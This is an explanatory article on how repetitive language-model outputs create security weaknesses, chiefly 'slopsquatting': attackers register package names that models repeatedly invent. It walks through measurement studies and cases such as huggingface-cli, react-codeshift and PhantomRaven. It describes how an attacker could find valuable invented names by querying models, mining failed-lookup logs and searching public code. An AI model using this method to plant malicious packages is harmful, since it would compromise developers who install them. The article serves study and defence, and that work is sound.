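# Predictable outputs of language models as a security weakness

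## Why models repeat themselves and when that helps an attacker

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and very large numbers of people send similar requests to the same few models. Many of those people get the same answer, including when that answer is wrong.

Repetition can help an attacker because the attacker can send the model the same request as other users and see what it tends to produce. Programmers install software packages by name from public registries, and models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker who learns which name a model tends to invent can register it and wait for people to install the package. Repeated requests can also show which passwords a model tends to write, so the attacker can try those first. Neither attack requires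 breaking into the model or its developer's systems.

### How a model picks its words

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are chunks of text such as short words, pieces of longer words, and punctuation marks. At each step, it uses the user's request and whatever it has already written to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate and much simpler procedure, the sampler, then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The model adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

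When two people send the same request to the same model, with nothing else in the conversation, the model samples both answers from the same probabilities, so the answers differ only through chance. Even fairly mild preferences for particular tokens can produce a lot of repetition. If the most likely token at each of five steps has a probability of 90%, the model produces the same five-token string about 59% of the time.

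Most services have a control called temperature, which adjusts the probabilities before a token is drawn. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. At 0.5 they become about 91%, 7% and 2%, and at 2 about 52%, 28% and 20%. At 0 the sampler should take the top token every time, but commercial services typically leave some randomness even then, according to *Vibe Password Generation*, a study by the AI security company Irregular.

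Raising the temperature narrows the gap between the most likely token and the rest, but it never changes their order. Providers also cap the temperature users can set, and at one provider's maximum, Irregular still got the same password more than once in ten tries.

### Why the answers bunch together

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree in one word, up to eight times each. Many familiar trees would have been valid answers, but 95% of the answers were "oak". Parikh repeated this for 96 categories, and in 28 of them a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. When told just to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

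People's answers also cluster, but less than models' answers do. Across 20 categories that psychologists had earlier given to American undergraduates, the most common answer made up an average of 36% of the students' first responses and 69% of the models' answers. The comparison is rough because the students were listing as many examples as they could, while the models gave one word.

Repetition is harder to measure in longer answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) covered more than 70 models and reported heavy repetition on open-ended questions, both within one model and between different ones. Its evidence relied on a numerical score for how close two texts are in meaning. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), by another team, tested that score on answers that share a prompt but express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and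 32% of those pairs also passed the 0.8 threshold for high similarity. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. Parikh's method avoids this problem because it uses one-word answers, which can be checked for exact matches.

Part of the cause is the text that models learn from. In pretraining, a model learns to predict an enormous body of writing, and much of that writing comes from the same public web whichever company is building the model. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) took a Llama model fresh from pretraining and trained it on about a thousand example exchanges so that it would answer requests. Thirty of the examples showed how to format a metaphor, but none touched the topics under test. The model still settled on a preferred image for four of the five topics. The researchers then planted one odd metaphor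 per topic, such as comparing time to a sandwich. The model did not pick up the sandwich comparison, and 48% of its metaphors for time were still rivers. When they instead planted the image that the model already favoured, its share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. The model adopted an odd image only after they planted five to seven copies of it.

That suggests the preferences were there from the start and later training brought them out. Word frequency alone doesn't explain them. Parikh found that the models' top answer was the most frequent of the available words in only 14 of the 96 categories, and it is still unclear what determines the top answer.

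The training that follows makes a model's answers even less varied. Developers first train the model to imitate sample answers (supervised fine-tuning), then push it toward answers that human raters or an automatic check score more highly. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed this process in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish a copy from every stage. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The two finished assistants kept 34% and 38% of the variety the model had before this training.

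Training on raters' preferences can exaggerate a modest majority. Suppose a model is equally likely to give answer A or answer B before this training, and 60% of raters prefer A, which makes the odds among raters 1.5 to 1. A common method called direct preference optimisation trains the model toward the preferred answer, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. If the weight on that penalty is 0.1, an ordinary choice, the ideal result of the training is those odds raised to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives A more than 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that, in general, the majority's answer ends up far more common than the majority's share of opinion. Raters also tend to favour the more conventional of two equally correct answers.

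Researchers disagree about which training stage narrows a model's answers most. In the open models that Parikh examined, it was the stage where models learn to imitate sample answers. In one model, the share of answers matching the most common answer across 105 models rose from 23% to 54% at that stage and barely changed afterwards. Karouzos and colleagues found that which stage mattered most depended on the data. One Olmo line lost 62% of its variety at the imitation stage, where its examples came from only two "teacher" models. The other line, with broader examples, lost 38% there and another 23% in preference training. Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model's answers too narrow, and in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), it sometimes brought an overly varied model closer to the target.

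Settings that users rarely change also affect how predictable a model's answers are. Irregular's researchers ran their password tests at a temperature of 0.7 without noticing at first, because the coding agent that wrote their scripts (a model that writes code and runs commands) had picked that value. Users who try to change the temperature may find that they can't. Parikh requested a temperature of 0 from 105 services, and 47 of them showed no change in the spread of their answers. Many services also turn on extra reasoning by default, and 22 of 25 models that let users turn it off gave more conventional answers with it on.

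### Average uncertainty and the first guess

Security engineers measure unpredictability in bits of entropy. A fair coin flip has one bit, a choice among eight equally likely values has three, and each added bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities. When the values are not equally likely, entropy is the average of the negative base-2 logarithm of each value's probability, weighted by that probability.

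Entropy is an average, so it can be high even when one output is easy to guess. Suppose a machine issues access codes, printing one particular code a third of the time and otherwise picking evenly among 2⁶⁰ others, which is roughly a billion billion. Its entropy is about 41 bits, the same as if it chose evenly among two trillion codes. But an attacker who tries the common code gets in a third of the time. With one guess on each of ten separate accounts, the chance of opening at least one is 98%.

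Min-entropy captures this by taking the base-2 logarithm of only the most likely value's probability, again without the minus sign. For the code machine that is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The US standards agency NIST uses min-entropy to judge sources of randomness because, as its *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* explains, it reflects how well an attacker does by guessing the most likely output. Min-entropy never exceeds ordinary entropy, and the two are equal only when all values are equally likely.

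Suppose a machine gives the same code a third of the time and otherwise picks at random from 2¹²⁰ codes. Its output averages about 81 bits of unpredictability, but an attacker who tries the common code first still succeeds a third of the time. Making the rare codes harder to guess doesn't protect the common one. Language models can behave much like this machine. Irregular estimated that one model's passwords averaged 27 bits, but 18 of 50 separate requests to that model returned the same password.

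An attacker's second guess can also be good. In Parikh's census, models that were asked for a condiment and did not say ketchup said mustard 91% of the time.

### What turns a regularity into a weakness

Most repetition is harmless. A model can give a hundred thousand people the same metaphor about rivers without helping an attacker. Repetition helps only when the attacker can observe the pattern, it recurs for other people, and something valuable depends on the answer.

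Observation is usually easy because the attacker can query the same public model as everyone else and count its answers. It is harder when the victim's model is private or when the answer depends on documents that only the victim has. Not knowing which model the victim uses may be a smaller obstacle than it seems, since Parikh compares consulting three assistants to drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution. But that finding is about one-word answers, so it doesn't show that different models invent the same package names.

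Recurrence is less reliable because other users rarely phrase a request exactly as the attacker did, and phrasing can matter a lot. Parikh's models answered "diamond" 30% of the time when asked for a gemstone and 88% when asked for a precious stone. Time matters less, at least over a few months, since the most common answer changed in only 2 of 31 categories between July and early October 2026. But a new release can still undo an attacker's preparation. The most common answer differed between two versions of DeepSeek in 40 of 96 categories, even though the two share pretraining.

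A predictable answer is useful to an attacker only if someone acts on it, by installing the package the model names, protecting an account with the password it generates, or letting its verdict settle a decision. The danger grows when a coding agent takes the action itself, because then it can happen without anyone reading the answer.

Security researchers worried about shared weaknesses long before language models. In 2003 most personal computers ran Microsoft's Windows, so a flaw in one machine was a flaw in nearly all of them. In *CyberInsecurity*, a report for an industry association that had long opposed Microsoft, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) called this a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. They argued that Nimda and Slammer spread so fast because these worms "did not have to guess much about the target computers". Extra copies of the same system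 don't protect against such attacks, so the report recommended using more than one kind of machine and more than one operating system to keep any single attack from reaching everything. This remedy probably helps less with language models, since Parikh's 105 models came from more than twenty developers and nearly all gave the same answer, "oak".

### Predictable mistakes and predictable right answers

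Much of the sameness in model outputs is what users want. Anyone who asks for the boiling point of water wants the same answer as everyone else, and some of the variety that training removes consists of wrong answers. On a set of short programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues attributed 38% of the lost variety to narrowing among correct solutions and the rest to the disappearance of wrong ones. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss was among correct answers.

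Whether a predictable answer is dangerous depends on the kind of question. The real name of a popular package is highly predictable, but an attacker can't register it because it already has an owner. If the model invents a package name that nobody owns, an attacker can register it. When a model generates passwords, any repetition is a defect because there is no right answer to converge on.

Different language models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random picking. On a second set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes were more alike,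 even between models from different companies, so improving accuracy may not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question about Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model gets about 80% of its answers right when its confidence is 80%. Abstention means declining to answer when confidence is low. Both can miss errors that models share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's Claude models on 46 hard questions, a small sample. The wrong answers they shared tended to come with high confidence, averaging roughly 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude. If a model abstains, an attacker has no name to register, but a model will not abstain when it is confident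 in a wrong answer.

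## Package names that models invent repeatedly

Packages are bundles of code published for others to reuse. Python programmers usually get them from a registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from one called npm. When a programmer runs an install command, a tool called a package manager looks up the exact name in the registry and downloads whatever package has that name.

When a model writes code, it usually begins with import lines, which load the packages the program uses, and sometimes includes the install command. If the model invents a package name, the command normally fails with a "not found" error, and the programmer loses a few minutes. But if an attacker has registered that name, the command works, and the attacker's code can run during installation. A coding agent may run the command itself.

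Anyone with an email address can register a name on PyPI or npm by publishing a package under it, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*).

The security researcher Bar Lanyado documented the problem in 2023, but the attack had no catchy name until April 2025. Nesbitt (2025), in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, recounts a conversation that month with Seth Larson, a developer at the Python Software Foundation, about the logs that registries keep of failed lookups. These logs list the non-existent packages that people have tried to install, so an attacker could use them to find the most valuable names to register. When Nesbitt said the attack needed a good name, Larson suggested "slopsquatting", from "slop", slang for low-quality AI output, and "typosquatting", the older trick of registering a misspelling of a popular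 package. Nesbitt posted the word on Mastodon, and by 8 April Gooding (2025) was explaining it on the blog of the security company Socket.

### The 2024 baseline

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, reports the first large measurement of invented package names. The researchers tested 16 models: three commercial ones from OpenAI and 13 open ones, which anyone can download and run. Half the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. A language model wrote the other half from the descriptions of popular packages. Fourteen models wrote code in both Python and JavaScript and two in Python only, producing 576,000 samples in total.

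A program's import lines don't always show which packages it needs, because they name modules, the units of code inside a package, and a module can have a different name from its package. For example, Python programmers install the image library Pillow under that name but import it as PIL. The researchers therefore took package names from any install commands in the answer, showed the model its own code and asked which packages the code needed, and asked the model which packages would help with the original question. They counted a name as hallucinated if it was missing from their January 2024 lists of all packages on PyPI and npm.

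On average, 5.2% of the packages that the commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates, 3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript, and the smallest CodeLlama had the highest, 35.71% in JavaScript. Together the models invented 205,474 different names.

The study's most quoted figure, 19.7%, is the share of package mentions that were invented (440,445 out of 2.23 million). It is often misread as a share of code snippets, as in the headline of The Decoder's *Slopsquatting*, "One in five AI code snippets contains fake libraries", but the researchers collected nearly four mentions per snippet. The figure also pools all 16 models. The three commercial models supplied about 17% of the mentions and less than 5% of the invented ones, so 19.7% mostly describes open models from 2023 and early 2024. The rate for OpenAI's models at the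 time was about a quarter as high.

Even the lower rates depend on how researchers prompt the model. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, found that 8% of the Python packages in GPT-4o-mini's answers to ordinary coding questions did not exist. When they asked it to recommend a package, the share rose to 37%. Lanyado's early tests found a rate of 24.2% for GPT-3.5, while Spracklen and colleagues measured 5.76% in Python. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the teams collected names in the same way.

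### How often the same name comes back

Spracklen and colleagues randomly selected 500 prompts that had already produced an invented package name and ran each ten more times to see whether the name recurred. They did this in Python with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, and small versions of CodeLlama and DeepSeek. The original name came back all ten times in 43% of cases, never in 39%, and exactly once in only about 3%.

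Most of that 43% must be names that the model picks almost every time it sees the prompt, rather than random errors. A name with a 50% chance of appearing in each run would appear in all ten less than 0.1% of the time, and a name with a 90% chance would do so only about a third of the time.

The 43% is probably higher than it would be for all the names that models might invent, because every prompt in the test had already produced an invented name. A name that a model gives 90% of the time is nine times as likely to turn up in that first run as one it gives 10% of the time. Temperature may matter too. In the main experiment, the models wrote code at a temperature of 0.7 but listed packages at 0.01, where a model nearly always takes its top choice. If the repeat test kept those settings, some of the repetition came from them, and people whose tools run at higher temperatures would see less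 of it. The test also repeated each prompt word for word, which different users rarely do.

### The same prompts on newer models

In April 2026 Churilov, an independent researcher, ran the 2024 study's 39,969 prompts once on each of five newer models and collected 199,840 answers, with five missing. Churilov then checked every candidate name against the live registries, which the 2024 study had not done.

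He checked each registry with two separate lookup services on 7 November 2026 and again the next day. He counted a name as absent only if all four lookups failed to find it. When the services disagreed, he marked the name as unknown and did not count it as invented. He also compared each package's creation date with the time of the model's answer, because a package published after the answer did not exist when the model named it.

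| Model | Invented, per package mention | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented package | Refused or gave no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
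| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

The gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least among the strongest ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, ranks in the middle of the commercial models, and the differences between it, Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini are too small to be sure of. Smaller open models, which many people run, may still do much worse, as Churilov points out.

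In 2024 the smaller models in a family tended to invent more names, but here the small Claude model, Haiku, invented fewer than the larger one. Churilov at first attributed this partly to Haiku having extra time to reason. He withdrew that explanation because his code never turned the feature on for either model, and he has no other explanation.

Churilov interprets the results as showing no progress among the best models, since Haiku's 3.63% is almost the same as GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% two years earlier. That match is partly a coincidence, because the 3.59% covers only Python, where Haiku's rate is 4.38%. In JavaScript, all five new models have lower rates than GPT-4 Turbo's 4.00%. The newer models therefore look somewhat worse than the best 2024 model in Python and clearly better in JavaScript.

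The two studies also collected names differently, even though they used the same prompts. Spracklen and colleagues got more than three package names per code sample from GPT-4 Turbo because they asked for lists. Churilov took names only from the install commands and import lines that the models wrote unprompted, and found about 0.7 per answer. This may help explain why two patterns from 2024 had reversed by 2026. In 2024, models invented packages more often in JavaScript than in Python, but in 2026 every model did so less often in JavaScript. Stack Overflow questions produced more invented packages than model-written prompts in 29 of the 30 tests in 2024, but fewer for all five models in 2026. Many Stack Overflow questions don't need a package, so asking for a list anyway probably produces some invented names that would never have appeared in the code.

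Churilov attributes the change in languages to naming conventions. Python package names may use hyphens, underscores or a single word, and a package often has a different name from its module. This gives a model more ways to produce a plausible but wrong name.

### What the corrections removed

The figures above come from the fourth version of Churilov's paper, from November 2026, which replaces all the numbers in the first three. Earlier articles quote a range of 4.62% to 6.10% and 127 names that all five models invented, both of which were too high. One example is *幽靈依賴* (張, 2026), a Taiwanese news article from the month before the correction.

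The largest mistake concerned import names. The earlier versions had treated a line that loads PIL as a reference to a package called PIL, when the code was correct and the package was Pillow. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Churilov removed 296 mentions from the count of invented names, which reduced it from 1,394 to 1,098. Of those removed, 189 were import names of real packages. Another 51 were packages that existed when the model named them but were too new to appear in the 2025 lists that the earlier versions used. A further 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name, such as ones containing a space. The remaining 12 were unclear cases and one spelling variant.

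Every model's rate fell by about a fifth as a result. The models at the bottom stayed in the same order, and the gap between Python and JavaScript remained. Part of that gap could still be a counting error, since Churilov's table covers only about 1,157 common import names and the problem mostly affects Python. But the Python rates are at least about twice the JavaScript rates, so the remaining errors would have to be large to explain the gap.

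Removing import names makes sense for measuring how often models are wrong, but those names may not be harmless. A programmer whose code fails because PIL is missing may well try to install "PIL", and the package manager will fetch whatever package has that name. Churilov partly allowed for this by keeping a name on the list of candidates if a model ever used it in an install command.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small coding models of the kind people run on their own machines. An automatic classifier sorted 823 package names and flagged 179 as hallucinated, but about half of the flagged names existed on PyPI. Several were the import names of well-known packages but belonged to different PyPI packages with suspicious-looking details. The classifier judged the packages by their listings, so this is not evidence of malware. However, a check for whether a name exists would have passed about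 half of the flagged names.

### Per mention and per answer

GPT-5.4-mini invented 5.02% of the packages it named, the highest rate among the five models. But only 2.15% of its answers contained an invented package, which was the lowest rate.

The two rates differ because they divide by different totals. Suppose a model gets 1,000 prompts, refuses 300 and names one package in each of its 700 answers. If 35 of those packages don't exist, the rate per mention is 35 out of 700, or 5%, and the rate per prompt is 35 out of 1,000, or 3.5%. Refusing more prompts lowers the rate per prompt without making the model more reliable when it does answer.

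GPT-5.4-mini refused or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. Excluding those prompts, about 3.1% of its answers contained an invented package, which ranks it third among the five models instead of lowest. "Refused" is slightly misleading because Churilov's category includes empty answers and the answer "none", and the instructions in the 2024 study had told models to reply "None" when a question needed no code. He ran this model only at its lowest reasoning setting, to save money.

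The per-mention rate indicates how far a programmer can trust a package name that a model has just given, and it is the one to compare with other studies. The per-answer rate is closer to how often people run into the problem. Neither rate measures how useful the names are to an attacker, because a thousand different invented names that appear once each give the same rate as one invented name that appears a thousand times.

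### Names that all five models invent

The 2026 data contain 2,282 different invented names. All five models produced the same 104 of them, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. An attacker who registered one of these 104 names could reach users of all five models without knowing which model each person used.

The 104 names that all five models invented are under 5% of the distinct names, but Churilov counted 2,699 mentions of them, which is 42% of the 6,363 invented mentions across the models. On average, each of the 104 appeared 26 times, while each of the other names appeared fewer than twice. This is partly because a name that comes up often has more chances to turn up in all five models. Each model saw each prompt only once, so these names recurred across different programming questions. That matters more to an attacker than a name recurring when someone repeats the same prompt ten times.

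An attacker could not register some of the 104 names. Four JavaScript names are in a namespace where only the existing project that owns it can publish, and PyPI also blocks some names. Churilov has not estimated how many of the 88 Python names can still be registered, and articles that say an attacker could register 53 names are relying on the old list.

Churilov also compared the models in pairs using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of names both models invented divided by the number of different names either invented. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. The average was 0.219, which for two lists of equal length means that about 36% of the names on each list also appear on the other. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest similarity, at 0.342, with 344 shared names out of 1,005. Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, which come from the same company, had nearly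 the lowest, at 0.176.

Older studies found much less overlap. Spracklen and colleagues reported that 81% of the distinct names came from only one of their 16 models. Li and Gao found an average overlap of 0.62% across four models, though it reached 6% between their two GPT models and 11% between their two Llama models. Those four models invented between a third and a half of the packages they named, so one-off inventions may have far outnumbered the shared ones. Counting distinct names also gives a name that appeared once the same weight as one that appeared fifty times. The 81% and 42% figures can therefore both fairly describe the same kind of behaviour.

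### Why different models arrive at the same name

Churilov suggests two reasons why different models invent the same package names. The first is that AI developers all train on much the same public web, where tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by a nickname or by the name of its module, so several models can pick up the same wrong name. The second is that models overextend naming rules. For instance, the JavaScript framework Ember gives its internal parts names that look like separate packages. A model that has learned this pattern writes an install command for a part that comes only with the main package. If either reason is right, a company that retrains its own model won't stop other companies' models from inventing the same names.

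He can't tell the two causes apart, and the evidence for either is circumstantial. Of the 104 shared names, 54 are one character away from a real package, which fits the idea that models are garbling names from their training data. But PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm has 4.2 million, and 81 of the 104 are within two characters of a registered name, so being close to a real name doesn't prove much.

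The prompt may be a third cause. Li and Gao found that between 5% and 11% of invented names, depending on the model, were a word from the question. Two models that copy the same word will invent the same name even if they were not trained on the same tutorial.

Evidence from Rust, whose packages are called crates, points toward confusion over real names. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) separated names that models had made up from real modules that models had treated as crates. Overlap between models averaged 0.44 for the misused modules and 0.16 for the made-up names, so models seem to agree more when they misuse a real name. This is a reason to be careful with overlap figures that include import names, although Churilov's average barely changed when he removed them.

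The Rust study also has counting problems. About 45% of the names behind its overall rate of 22% were real modules. Five of the ten most frequent "invented" names look like ordinary Rust types with a stray character attached, which suggests that the program extracting the names sometimes misread the code. A name in Rust source code doesn't trigger a download by itself, because the programmer has to list the crate in a separate file.

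Few of the names that models invent seem to be memories of packages that have since been deleted. Spracklen and colleagues found that only 0.17% of the invented Python names were deleted packages, while 8.7% were real JavaScript packages that the model had offered for Python. Models also don't seem to invent more names for recent topics just because the packages are too new to appear in their training data. Prompts about topics from 2023 produced about 10% more inventions in 2024, and they still gave higher rates in 2026 (5.44% against 4.79% for the prompts that a model wrote, and 3.10% against 2.28% for Stack Overflow questions), when the newer models had presumably read plenty of text from 2023. A likelier reason is that people have written less about those packages.

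### Limits of the 2026 figures

Churilov asked each question once, which is enough to estimate a rate but not to show how often a given name returns when someone repeats the question. The 43% from the repeat test therefore still rests on four models from 2023 and 2024. Asking once also probably makes the overlap figures too low. If a model invents a certain name on half of its tries, it has an even chance of not producing it on its only try, and the name can then seem unique to another model.

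The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them. That would make the 2026 rates look better than they are, and Churilov did not run new prompts to check. He also chose to look only at the most common install commands, so he missed some names. DeepSeek's service returned a different version label from the one he had requested, so one of the five models may have changed during the test.

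The largest gap in this evidence is that all five models answered from memory, without search or access to the registry, while many programmers now use agents that can look up a package before installing it. Churilov says that such lookups could eliminate invented names. In *Package Hallucinations*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) expect lookups to reduce them but not end them. By their rough calculation, even a rate of a fraction of a percent would produce tens of thousands of fictitious packages a day across tens of millions of code completions. That figure counts the names models suggest rather than the packages people install.

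## Invented package names that somebody registered

An invented package name does no harm until somebody registers it and other people install the package. Both have happened, but in the two best-documented cases a security researcher registered the name and put nothing harmful in the package. There is less evidence about real attackers, and much of it relies on guesses about why someone chose a particular name.

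### huggingface-cli

Lanyado's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, a March 2024 post for Lasso Security, follows up on his 2023 work. He put 47,803 "how to" programming questions to four models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro and a Cohere model. All four models had 215 invented package names in common.

An attacker could not have used all of the invented names collected. The programming language Go has no central package registry, and many of the invented Go package names pointed to web domains or user accounts that already had owners. The registry for Microsoft's .NET reserves certain prefixes, so an outsider can't publish a package whose name starts with "Microsoft" or "Google".

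Language models repeatedly invented a Python package called huggingface-cli. The name is a real command from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the package that installs it is called huggingface_hub. PyPI had no package called huggingface-cli until December 2023, when Lanyado uploaded an empty one as a test.

Automated scanners download almost every new package, so he also uploaded a dummy under a nonsense name that nobody would type and used its downloads to estimate how many came from scanners. He reported more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads of huggingface-cli in three months. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a lower figure of more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024.

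The dummy makes it fairly clear that the name attracted the downloads, but not why people used it. Someone who types the command "huggingface-cli" every day could easily assume the package has the same name, without asking a model. The DeepLearning.AI item lists generated code, mistaken forum advice and user error as possible sources.

The download count also doesn't show how many people installed the package. A build server that reinstalls its packages before every test can add dozens of downloads in a day, while an office that keeps its own copy of the registry might add one for a hundred programmers. The 30,000 downloads are good evidence that an attacker could have reached many machines under that name, but weak evidence of how many installs began with a model's suggestion.

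The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024) reported that by February 2024 the installation instructions for GraphTranslator, an Alibaba research project, included a command to install huggingface-cli. Lanyado found the name in the code repositories of several other large companies too. The Register blamed AI for Alibaba's mistake, but nobody has shown where the person who wrote the instructions got the command. Until Alibaba corrected the page, anyone who followed the instructions would have installed the package without consulting a model.

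### react-codeshift

A JavaScript package name was copied much more widely. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen (2026), a researcher at the security company Aikido, describes searching public code for npx commands that named packages nobody had ever published. The npx tool fetches a package from npm and runs it in one step. One of the unpublished names, react-codeshift, appeared in more than 200 GitHub repositories.

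He traced it to a single change that a developer made to a public repository on 17 October 2025. The change added 47 "skills", which are text files of instructions that a coding agent loads for a particular kind of task. A language model had written them, apparently without human review. At least two of the files contained instructions to run react-codeshift to modernise old code. The name looks like a blend of two real tools for rewriting code automatically, Facebook's jscodeshift and the React team's react-codemod.

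Other people then copied the repository. About 100 of the copies were forks, GitHub's one-click duplicates, which kept the file in the same place. One user put the skill into more than 30 of their repositories. A few people moved it to different folders, and someone translated it into Japanese. One copy used bunx instead of npx in the command, but both tools fetch from the same registry. By 14 January 2026 the name was in 237 repositories, and that day Eriksen registered it and published an empty package.

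Eriksen recorded about 74 downloads on the first day and then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five. Scanners and mirrors (copies of the registry) normally download a new package 60 to 100 times on the first day and then stop, so he attributes the later downloads to agents following the skill files. That is plausible, but a person running the command from the same file would look the same in the statistics. Either way, 237 repositories produced about two downloads a day, against more than 300 a day for huggingface-cli. Most copies of the skill files were probably unused, and none were in a major project.

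Eriksen does not report asking any model for a package and getting react-codeshift back. He infers that a model invented the name because it first appeared in machine-written files and resembles two real names, which seems convincing enough. It hardly matters whether other models would invent it again, because people repeated the name after a model had produced it once. An attacker could also have found it as Eriksen did, by searching public code. So the rates at which models repeat invented names don't set an upper limit on this kind of exposure.

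### PhantomRaven

Both packages were harmless. The case most often cited as a real slopsquatting attack is PhantomRaven, which Koi Security (2025) discovered that October. Someone had published 126 packages on npm since August, and people and machines had downloaded them more than 86,000 times.

The packages contained only a harmless greeting, but their lists of dependencies (the other packages they needed) pointed to an outside server. During installation, npm downloaded hidden code from that server and ran it. Many security scanners missed this code because they check only what is on npm. The hidden code collected email addresses, details of the computer, and settings from the systems that companies use to build and test software.

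Koi Security called the names slopsquatting. One of them was "unused-imports", a shortened form of eslint-plugin-unused-imports, which is a real add-on for the code-checking tool ESLint. The company argued that an AI assistant might offer the short name as a simpler alternative, but it did not report any test in which an assistant suggested one of the 126 names. It also said some developers had installed the packages on AI advice, but gave no evidence of how those developers had chosen them.

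People can make the same mistake without a language model's help. ESLint's settings files have long let programmers leave out the "eslint-plugin-" prefix, so the short form is familiar to its users. Other names on the list resemble those of internal packages at companies such as Airbnb and GitLab. Registering such names is an older trick called dependency confusion, in which a company's tools fetch a stranger's public package instead of the private one with the same name.

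Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, describe another 88 packages from the same source, published between November 2025 and February 2026. They also use the word slopsquatting, but they explain one large group of names as relying on developers to type a package name without its prefix. Models may also omit the prefix, since they learn from what people write, but nobody has measured how often a model gives these names.

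PhantomRaven may not have been an attack. In March 2026 the packages' author contacted Misal and Raj of the security company Endor Labs and said that the aim was to show organisations that they were vulnerable and to claim rewards for reporting it. The author had by then removed the data-collecting code. Misal and Raj softened their article and wrote that no passwords or access keys appeared to have left the victims' machines, although Koi Security had described active theft of both. They still objected that the code gathered far more data than a demonstration needed, that the packages contained no mention of research, and that the author had kept changing account names.

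The 86,000 downloads need the same caution as Lanyado's 30,000. They average about 680 for each of the 126 packages. If each package drew the 60 to 100 first-day downloads that Eriksen considers normal, scanners and mirrors account for roughly a tenth of the total. That is a minimum, because publishing a new version of a package can trigger more scans.

After its exposure, unused-imports was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. In *What is Slopsquatting?*, also written for Aikido, Durnas suggests that the developers were following AI recommendations, reinstalling software that already depended on the package, or reading outdated instructions. On whether slopsquatting is already happening, Durnas writes "We think so", but adds that Aikido can't prove what the people choosing these names intend.

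### Two reports from August 2026

In August 2026 someone published more than 700 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours. The packages installed software that lets an attacker control the victim's computer. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* calls the campaign slopsquatting in its title, but the text says that the names are either slopsquatted or randomly generated, and it reports no test of whether any model suggests them.

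Random generation seems much more likely. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) counted 846 packages in the same campaign and found that many of the names combined a few recurring terms, such as "bnpl" (buy now, pay later), with other words. It doesn't mention models. OpenSourceMalware suspects a link to an earlier campaign that focused on Russian banks and mobile payments, which would explain the words better than invention by a coding assistant.

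A smaller incident that month more closely resembles the attack researchers had described. Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, retells press reports about an engineer at the software company Softjourn whose coding agent recommended a malicious package. Softjourn requires staff to check every package an AI suggests. The engineer looked up the source code, found a repository a few days old with almost no downloads, and didn't install the package.

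Churchill writes that the model invented the name and an attacker had already registered it. That would explain how the model named a package only days old, which it could not have learned about from its training data. The agent may instead have found the malicious package by searching the web or the registry, in which case the attacker got it in front of the agent without the model inventing a name. Churchill doesn't say whether the agent could search. In either case, a careful person stopped the install and nobody lost anything.

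### What happened to 2,282 invented names

All these cases began with a package that someone had noticed, so they are poor evidence of how common the attack is. Churilov instead took the 2,282 names that his five models had invented in April 2026 and checked which ones somebody had registered by 7 November. He found 25, or about 1%.

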